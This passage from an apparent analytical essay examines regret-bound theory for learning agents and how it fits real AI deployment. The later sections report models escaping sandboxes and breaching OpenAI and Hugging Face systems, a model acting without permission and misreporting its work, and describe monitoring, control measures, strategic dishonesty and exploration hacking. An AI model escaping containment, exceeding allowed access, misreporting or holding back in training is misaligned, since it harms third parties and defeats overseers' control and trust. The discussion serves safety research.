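Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) proved in *Transformers as Decision Makers* that transformers can carry out several well-known algorithms in this way. One is LinUCB, a version of UCB for actions with known features, where the expected payout is a weighted sum of the features and the agent has to learn the weights. In the construction, successive layers carry out the steps of a calculation that estimates these weights from the record. The network then adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks an action. About √T layers are enough for T pulls,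 ignoring constants and logarithms.

Lin and colleagues also construct a network that carries out a slightly randomised version of UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for finite episodic MDPs. The network needs 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, so 20-step episodes need only 48 layers. But with ten states, five actions and 1,000 episodes, each layer has on the order of ten billion hidden units. The width grows with the square of the number of states, so the construction is no help in environments with many objects, which have many states.

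These sizes are sufficient, though smaller networks might also work. The networks still have to grow with the number of pulls or episodes, so the theorems show that a large enough network exists for each horizon. They don't show that any one network keeps learning forever, which vanishing regret would require.

The constructions also use a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines different parts of its input. Lin and colleagues chose it for technical reasons and expect softmax attention, the standard form, to perform well too. According to *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), theorists have since begun to study how transformers with softmax attention evaluate a policy in context.

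### How much training the theorems require

The existence of suitable weights doesn't mean that training will find them. Lin and colleagues address this by comparing the trained network with the algorithm it imitates. For LinUCB, they prove that the regret over T pulls, averaged over the distribution of training bandits, is at most about

d · √T · log T + T² · √(log(𝒩T/δ)/n).

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of training records, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. 𝒩 measures how many substantially different algorithms the network could represent, and its logarithm grows like T^3.5 · d² · A³, where A is the number of actions. The first term is the regret of LinUCB, and the second is the regret added by imitating it imperfectly.

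A choice between two slot machines can be treated as a problem with two features and two actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the extra loss from imitation exceeds the worst possible loss over 100 pulls until the network has been trained on about 3 trillion records. For 1,000 pulls, the required number of records is about 300,000 times larger. Real networks learn such games from far less data, so this is another guarantee that is much looser than actual performance.

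For DPT, the number of training records in the theorem also grows in proportion to a factor that measures how differently the imitated algorithm and the rule that chose the recorded pulls behave. If coin tosses chose the pulls and the imitated algorithm is Thompson sampling, which soon settles on one machine, this factor almost doubles with each later pull. Over 100 pulls it could approach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A better rule for choosing the pulls reduces the factor. With algorithm distillation it is 1, because the network imitates the algorithm that produced the records.

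The theorem also assumes that some network in the class comes close to the imitated algorithm, and that training finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. The second assumption leaves out gradient descent, which in practice stops at some reasonably good setting of the weights. AISI points out that different runs with the same architecture can end in qualitatively different solutions. Lin and colleagues' proof that training works therefore depends on the optimisation succeeding, which they haven't proved.

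### Testing whether a trained network samples from a posterior

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on three kinds of bandit, in which rewards follow a bell curve, are all or nothing, or depend on known features. They then tested whether the trained transformers met two conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy, whatever its prior.

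One condition is that records with the same relevant content must lead to the same choice. If a machine's payout rate never changes, two payouts followed by a failure give the same information as a failure followed by two payouts, so reordering the record must not change the network's probabilities. For many types of payout, only certain totals matter, such as the number of pulls of each machine and the sum of its payouts.

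The other condition is that the network's current probability must equal the average of its possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely it predicts each outcome to be. Suppose it gives machine A a probability of 70% and a payout on the next pull a probability of 60%. If a payout would raise the figure for A to 80% and a failure would lower it to 55%, the average is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%, which meets the condition. If the two figures were 85% and 60%, the average would be 75%. The network's predictions would then imply that new evidence will raise the probability for A on average, so the current figure should already be higher.

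Checking this condition requires the network to predict future payouts, but DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict payouts. One learns to predict the best action and its payout, and the other learns to continue the records of a good algorithm.

All three networks violated the condition on equivalent records in every kind of bandit and at every record length tested, whether they collected the record themselves or received a finished one. The two variants also violated the condition on changes of mind. The violations remained when Chen and colleagues forced the networks to ignore the order of the record, so the position markers that a transformer attaches to its input aren't the only cause.

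A violation doesn't have to hurt performance much. With enough data, the tests can detect even a small systematic difference in the average probabilities, and the networks failed the tests even where they performed much like Thompson sampling. In bandits with bell-curve payouts, however, DPT in its default setting had a visible gap in regret relative to Thompson sampling.

These results are compatible with Kosoy's claim. She said she makes no strong claims about what the algorithms do internally, only about their regret, and an algorithm can have low regret without sampling from a posterior, as UCB does. But the results make her claim harder to prove. The easiest proof would be to show that a trained transformer is a posterior sampler, because the regret bounds already proved for posterior sampling would then apply to it. Since these transformers aren't posterior samplers, someone has to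 prove that their deviations from posterior sampling are small enough to keep regret low, or bound their regret directly.

Chen and colleagues took the idea for the second test from Falck and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral fail a similar condition when they learn from examples in a prompt. Those models are now several generations old. The test also measured the consistency of their predictions, and a model can choose well even when its predictions are inconsistent.

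Measuring a language model's regret in a bandit is more direct, but short games can be misleading. Suppose a model tries each of the two machines from the first example a few times and then stays with whichever is ahead. If it settles on the worse machine in 20% of games, its expected regret is about two cents per pull. After 100 pulls that is $2, which is better than the $5 lost by tossing a coin, and in a typical game the model seems to play almost perfectly. After a million pulls it is about $20,000, while UCB guarantees at most $832. To detect this failure, researchers have to measure how the average regret grows with the length of the game, and how often the model permanently stops trying the better machine.

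### Environments unlike the training data

Lin and colleagues bound the average regret over the distribution that the training bandits come from, so a network can satisfy the bound and still fail as soon as that distribution changes. If the first machine was the best in every training bandit, the ideal network ignores its record of past pulls and always pulls the first machine. Its average regret in training is zero, but if someone swaps the machines, it keeps pulling the first one and loses ten cents each time.

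The same can happen if the swapped order is rare in training rather than absent. If it makes up one bandit in 1,000, a network that ignores it has an average normalised regret of at most 0.001. More generally, AISI points out that infinitely many functions fit the same training data and differ elsewhere. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of its architecture and training method to favour some functions over others. Developers can reduce the mismatch between training and use by continuing to train the model on what it encounters in use. According to AISI, this gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still happen.

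*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this failure in which the network remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly all training mazes. A network might learn to find the cheese or to go to the corner, and both earn almost the same reward in training. When the cheese is elsewhere in a new maze, a network that learned to go to the corner navigates skilfully there instead of to the cheese.

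Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training allows a policy to pursue the wrong goal, in this case reaching the corner of a maze. Let α be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner can be a serious mistake, and let ε be how far the trained policy's average value may fall below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but pursues the corner perfectly after deployment.

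For example, suppose that one training maze in 1,000 has the cheese outside the corner and that training gets within 0.01 of the optimum. A policy of always going to the corner reduces the average value in training by at most 0.001, well within the 0.01 tolerance. If 90% of the mazes after deployment have the cheese outside the corner, and missing it in those mazes loses more than 0.8, the policy loses more than 0.72 on average. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but whether training produces it depends on the network's inductive biases.

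Their alternative is to minimise worst-case regret. An adversary picks the mazes in which the network does worst compared with an optimal mouse, and the network trains on those. If the network goes to the corner every time, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the network learns to look for the cheese.

The proof that this works in the basic version relies on the network seeing the whole maze. Some policy is therefore optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and so average regret of at most ε over any collection of mazes, however rare they were in ordinary training. In the example, the possible loss after deployment falls from more than 0.72 to 0.01. If the adversary finds only approximately the worst mazes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error.

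An appendix extends the result to partial observability. When the network can't observe everything that matters, even the best policy may have some regret in the worst case, and the bound increases by that amount. For the two-button panel, where a coin toss is the best policy, the bound is one half plus ε. Training against an adversary can make a network use information it would otherwise ignore, but it can't supply missing information.

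The theorem requires that the adversary can choose any maze the agent will meet after deployment, and that the reward is reliable in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers often get the reward wrong in the rare cases that matter here. The adversary also has to know or estimate how well an optimal agent would have done, which is much easier for a maze than for most real tasks. Regret here is measured only for the finished policy. The network can fail in any number of mazes during training, so the theorem doesn't show that it is safe to let a network learn in a world with traps.

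Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained networks in randomly generated grid worlds to see how closely practice matches the theory. They compared domain randomization, the standard method of training on situations drawn from a fixed distribution, with several methods that look for high-regret situations. The networks trained by domain randomization pursued the wrong goal. The regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often. But they didn't always find a policy with small worst-case regret, and some of their networks still pursued the wrong goal.

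Both sides of the dispute between Kosoy and Byrnes can find support in this work. The proof excludes corner-seeking networks without making any claims about a network's internal workings or goals, as Kosoy's comparison with cryptography suggests it should. But the proof assumes that training reaches a policy with nearly minimal worst-case regret. That assumption failed for the networks that still pursued the wrong goal, and explaining when it holds may well require the theory of learned goals that Byrnes says is missing.

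## What deployed AI agents and their safety documents show

Regret theorems that assume resets fit the training of AI agents fairly well but fit their deployment badly. During training, the developer adjusts a network's weights in millions of small steps. After release, the weights stay largely fixed, and the agent adapts only within its context, which contains the user's instructions, the files it opens and the results of its actions.

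### Resets in training, one life in use

To train an agent by reward, a developer typically gives it a task inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system that holds everything the task needs. The agent attempts the task, a grader scores the result, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The next attempt starts in a fresh sandbox, so an agent that deletes every file loses some reward but does no lasting damage. This is the simplest form of episodic learning, and it satisfies the reset assumption as long as the agent can't affect anything outside the sandbox.

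Episodic theorems assume that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, while the learner keeps what it has learned. Deployment reverses this. When a user opens a new session, the agent starts without what it learned in the previous one, unless it saved notes, but the effects of its earlier actions on the world remain.

| | Training in a sandbox | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
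| After a mistake | The developer starts a fresh copy | The effects remain |
| What the agent has learned | Stays in the weights | Lasts for the session, or as long as any saved notes |
| Hidden state | The developer can inspect the sandbox afterwards | Nobody sees all of it |
| Reward | A grader scores every attempt | Usually no score |

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong directory in one task out of 10,000. If its weights are fixed, it does so about 100 times in every million tasks, so its regret grows linearly with the number of tasks, however well it learns within a session. Developers study such mistakes and train new versions, so one could count a developer and all its models as a single learner, whose regret might well be sublinear. But that learner discovers many traps only when one of its models falls into them.

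OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: researchers train and test a model in sandboxes, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and the public gets access. The model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's behaviour, and more on the model's alignment later. The stages therefore take the model from a resettable sandbox towards an environment that nobody can reset.

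The fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. AISI warns that a safety guarantee from training is moot if its effect wears off after a week of conversation with users. It asks for theory on how quickly this happens, especially in agents with long-term memory.

### When the real environment was larger than the sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been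 communicating with one another.

Each agent's environment was meant to be a single sandbox with a test inside it, but the real environment also contained about 1,200 other agents, the infrastructure they all ran on and another company. No theorem about the class "one agent in one sandbox" covers that. Restarting the sandboxes would have restored the tests but not Hugging Face's systems. The assumption that the environment can be reset therefore failed along with the assumption that the true environment belongs to the class. This is to be expected, because a reset usually restores only what the developer included in their model of the environment.

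Evidence against the assumption of isolation had existed for about two months. OpenAI reports that agents used a shared internal service to communicate in May, then compromised the same service in early July and caused an outage.

The test's reward was a separate problem. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security issue, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it now attributes the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Suppose an agent that stays within the rules scores 0.6 on such a test and an agent that breaks out scores 0.9. The rule-following agent then has a regret of 0.3 under the test's own reward, so a regret bound on that reward would have favoured the break-in.

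In September, a configuration error let another model reach the live internet during a training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. An agent that acts once a second could take up to 1,080 actions in those 18 minutes. Whether that response is fast enough depends on how soon the agent can do something irreversible.

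OpenAI's newer monitoring system would have given more time to respond in the July incident. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through it, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a favourable test, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after studying the same incident, and agents in a recording can't react to a monitor.

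Most public information about these events comes from OpenAI. METR investigated the July incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood says that some important information remained redacted and that checking OpenAI's own report was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI says that the guardrails in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The incidents don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, since the July models were running without some of their safeguards. Calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

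The incidents count against assuming, without checking, that a developer's sandbox is an environment with resets. They do not refute any regret theorem, because nobody had proved a bound for these models and the premises of the existing bounds were false for them.

It is also unclear whether an agent built on the advisor theorems would have behaved better. Kosoy's 2019 agent acts alone only if, under every remaining hypothesis, its advisor might take the same action. A careful tester serving as advisor would never break into another company, so this rule might have stopped the agent even if none of its hypotheses described the damage. But the proof doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

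OpenAI has responded by restricting the real environment. It now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access. It has cut whole computing clusters off from the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This approach changes the real environment to fit a narrow class, instead of widening the class until it includes the real environment, as Kosoy's programme would. A regret bound applies just as well when engineers have made its premise true. But the evidence that the premise is true consists of failed escape attempts, and a more capable model may succeed. The approach also stops at the end of training, because a deployed agent that can't affect anything outside a sandbox is of little use.

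### Asking a person first

Many deployed agents ask for permission before they take certain actions. This resembles the delegation in the advisor theorems, but differs in how the decision to ask is made. In Kosoy's algorithm, a fixed rule determines when the agent delegates, and nothing the agent learns can switch the rule off. The software around a deployed agent can enforce such a rule for a list of actions, for example by holding every payment until the user confirms it. For any other action, whether the agent asks depends on the model's judgement, which is a product of training.

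OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because this judgement was poor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model would go ahead with a task without asking the user, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the newspaper that the model was worse in this respect than its predecessor. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model will be better at knowing when to ask.

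The same model was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. That undermines approval, because a user who approves a plan usually relies on the agent's description of it. In the theorems, the agent watches the advisor act, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

Requests for approval also don't become rarer for deployed agents the way they do in the theorems. Kosoy's agent remembers every answer, so the share of steps it delegates tends to zero. A deployed agent without saved notes may ask the same question in every session, and a user who has agreed 500 times may stop reading it. Developers can store the answers or train on them, but then they must decide which other cases each answer covers.

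OpenAI's monitoring adds a different kind of advisor, which steps in after the agent has acted. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The advisor theorems also use this cautious default of stopping when in doubt. But because the action has already happened, the monitoring protects against a trap only if the agent needs several steps to reach it, as it did in July. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

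### What companies base safety decisions on

A developer who used a regret bound to support the release of an AI system would naturally put it in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured and defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Engineers have long used them in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

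In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

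Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report, in which they look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk independently. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run when a new finding undermines the argument.

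Neither Bu's summary nor The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions a regret bound or any other theorem about learning. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they concern the phase with resets. Much of what they require is meant to ensure that the resets work.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the company judges severe risks by testing each model, comparing the results with tiers of dangerous capability, consulting experts and reaching a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The framework's sections on risk assessment, risk tiers and mitigation contain no regret bound. Other developers' policies have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compares rely on evaluations, typically during training and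 before and after deployment, and on conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate. These documents show that developers can make major safety decisions without regret bounds, though some may still use them elsewhere.

In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a single test of a model's capabilities as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw those capabilities out. A safety decision needs an upper limit on harm. At present, judgement and safety margins substitute for that limit, but a regret bound could provide one.

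OpenAI also reasons from small systems to large ones. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Kosoy distrusts this kind of inference, but her theorems don't yet provide an alternative for neural networks, so evidence from smaller runs is better than none.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines rely on listing risks, a weakness Kosoy wants proofs to avoid. He would also like developers to count every attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident, even when a safeguard prevents it. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, counting attempts gives a developer about 100 times as many observations of a rare failure.

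### A safety case that uses average regret

One proposed safety argument depends on a regret-type guarantee. It uses debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer and point out each other's errors, so that a human can judge work that would be too hard to check unaided. According to AISI's research agenda, which draws on a 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, some debate methods can show that a system is honest in all but a small fraction of cases. New kinds of questions in deployment could raise that fraction, and continued training on those questions is supposed to keep it low.

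As with other continued training, the resulting regret bound holds only on average. If it limits additional dishonest answers after T questions to √T, there could be as many as 100 after 10,000 questions and 1,000 after a million. This may be good enough for an assistant whose mistakes colleagues can find and correct. AISI's counterexample is automated AI research in which a single error could let a model copy itself out of the company's control.

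An average also doesn't show which cases go wrong. A system with harmful goals could stay within the bound by being dishonest only on the few questions that mattered most. AISI therefore asks how developers could restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

One of its suggestions is to apply the continued training to candidate actions before the agent carries one out. The agent can discard any candidate that a reviewer rejects, so this would restore something like a reset in the middle of a one-life deployment. It works only if a reviewer can recognise the harm in an action that hasn't happened yet. Like the theorems on transformers, the debate argument also gives a guarantee that holds only if training comes close enough to the state it should reach.

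### What the Alignment Project asks of theorists

AISI's Alignment Project lists problems for researchers to solve, several of them from Kosoy's agenda. The most directly relevant is to find an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear when the environment contains traps and may also lie outside the hypothesis class. AISI says that such a bound would be the first formal way to address cases where one catastrophic action or a small error in the model voids a safety guarantee.

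The problem can't be solved without an extra assumption. Suppose the class contains only a panel where button A leads to heaven, but on the real panel button B does. An agent without help has no reason to press B, so its regret can be maximal. Any solution must give the agent an advisor, limit how far the real environment can be from the class, or use a weaker standard of comparison, as incomplete models do. AISI proposes password games as the test case. In Kosoy's version, a wrong password only sends the agent back to the start, so researchers would have to add a trap, such as an account that locks after three wrong guesses.

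Another problem is similar to the one the advisor theorems address. AISI asks whether an agent could decline to act on unsafe or uncertain cases while keeping the regret to the human bounded and letting the overseer learn as much as possible. Declining has a drawback in training, because the developer can't learn from the model's answers to the hardest cases.

AISI also wants theory for rewards that depend on things the agent never observes, such as suffering or biodiversity. An agent that can't identify the true reward might still find lower and upper limits for it. If deleting an old backup is worth somewhere between −1,000 and 1, the agent can refuse without knowing the exact value. As with incomplete models, the agent would refuse almost everything if the limits were too wide.

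AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a separate part of the agenda, covers the systems that companies train today. Despite its title, it is mostly a call for experiments and training methods, and none of the problems it lists is to prove a regret bound. Two of them show what such a bound would miss.

One problem is exploitable search. Suppose that 1,000 different programs would pass every test for a coding task, and that ten of them contain a vulnerability an attacker could use later. All 1,000 earn full reward, so the agent has zero regret whichever it submits. An agent that chose among them at random would submit a vulnerable one about once in 100 tasks, but a malicious agent could do so every time. Low regret gives no protection here, because the reward doesn't distinguish the vulnerable programs from the others. AISI is looking for methods that force the model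 to choose at random among such equally rewarded options.

The other is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids its best answers during training so that the training won't change it. Regret proofs for algorithms such as UCB depend on a rule that makes the algorithm try uncertain options. A network trained by reward has no such rule, and its behaviour determines which answers get graded. AISI suggests a check for models that compete with each other, as in debate. Researchers would freeze one model and continue training its opponent. If the frozen model's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.
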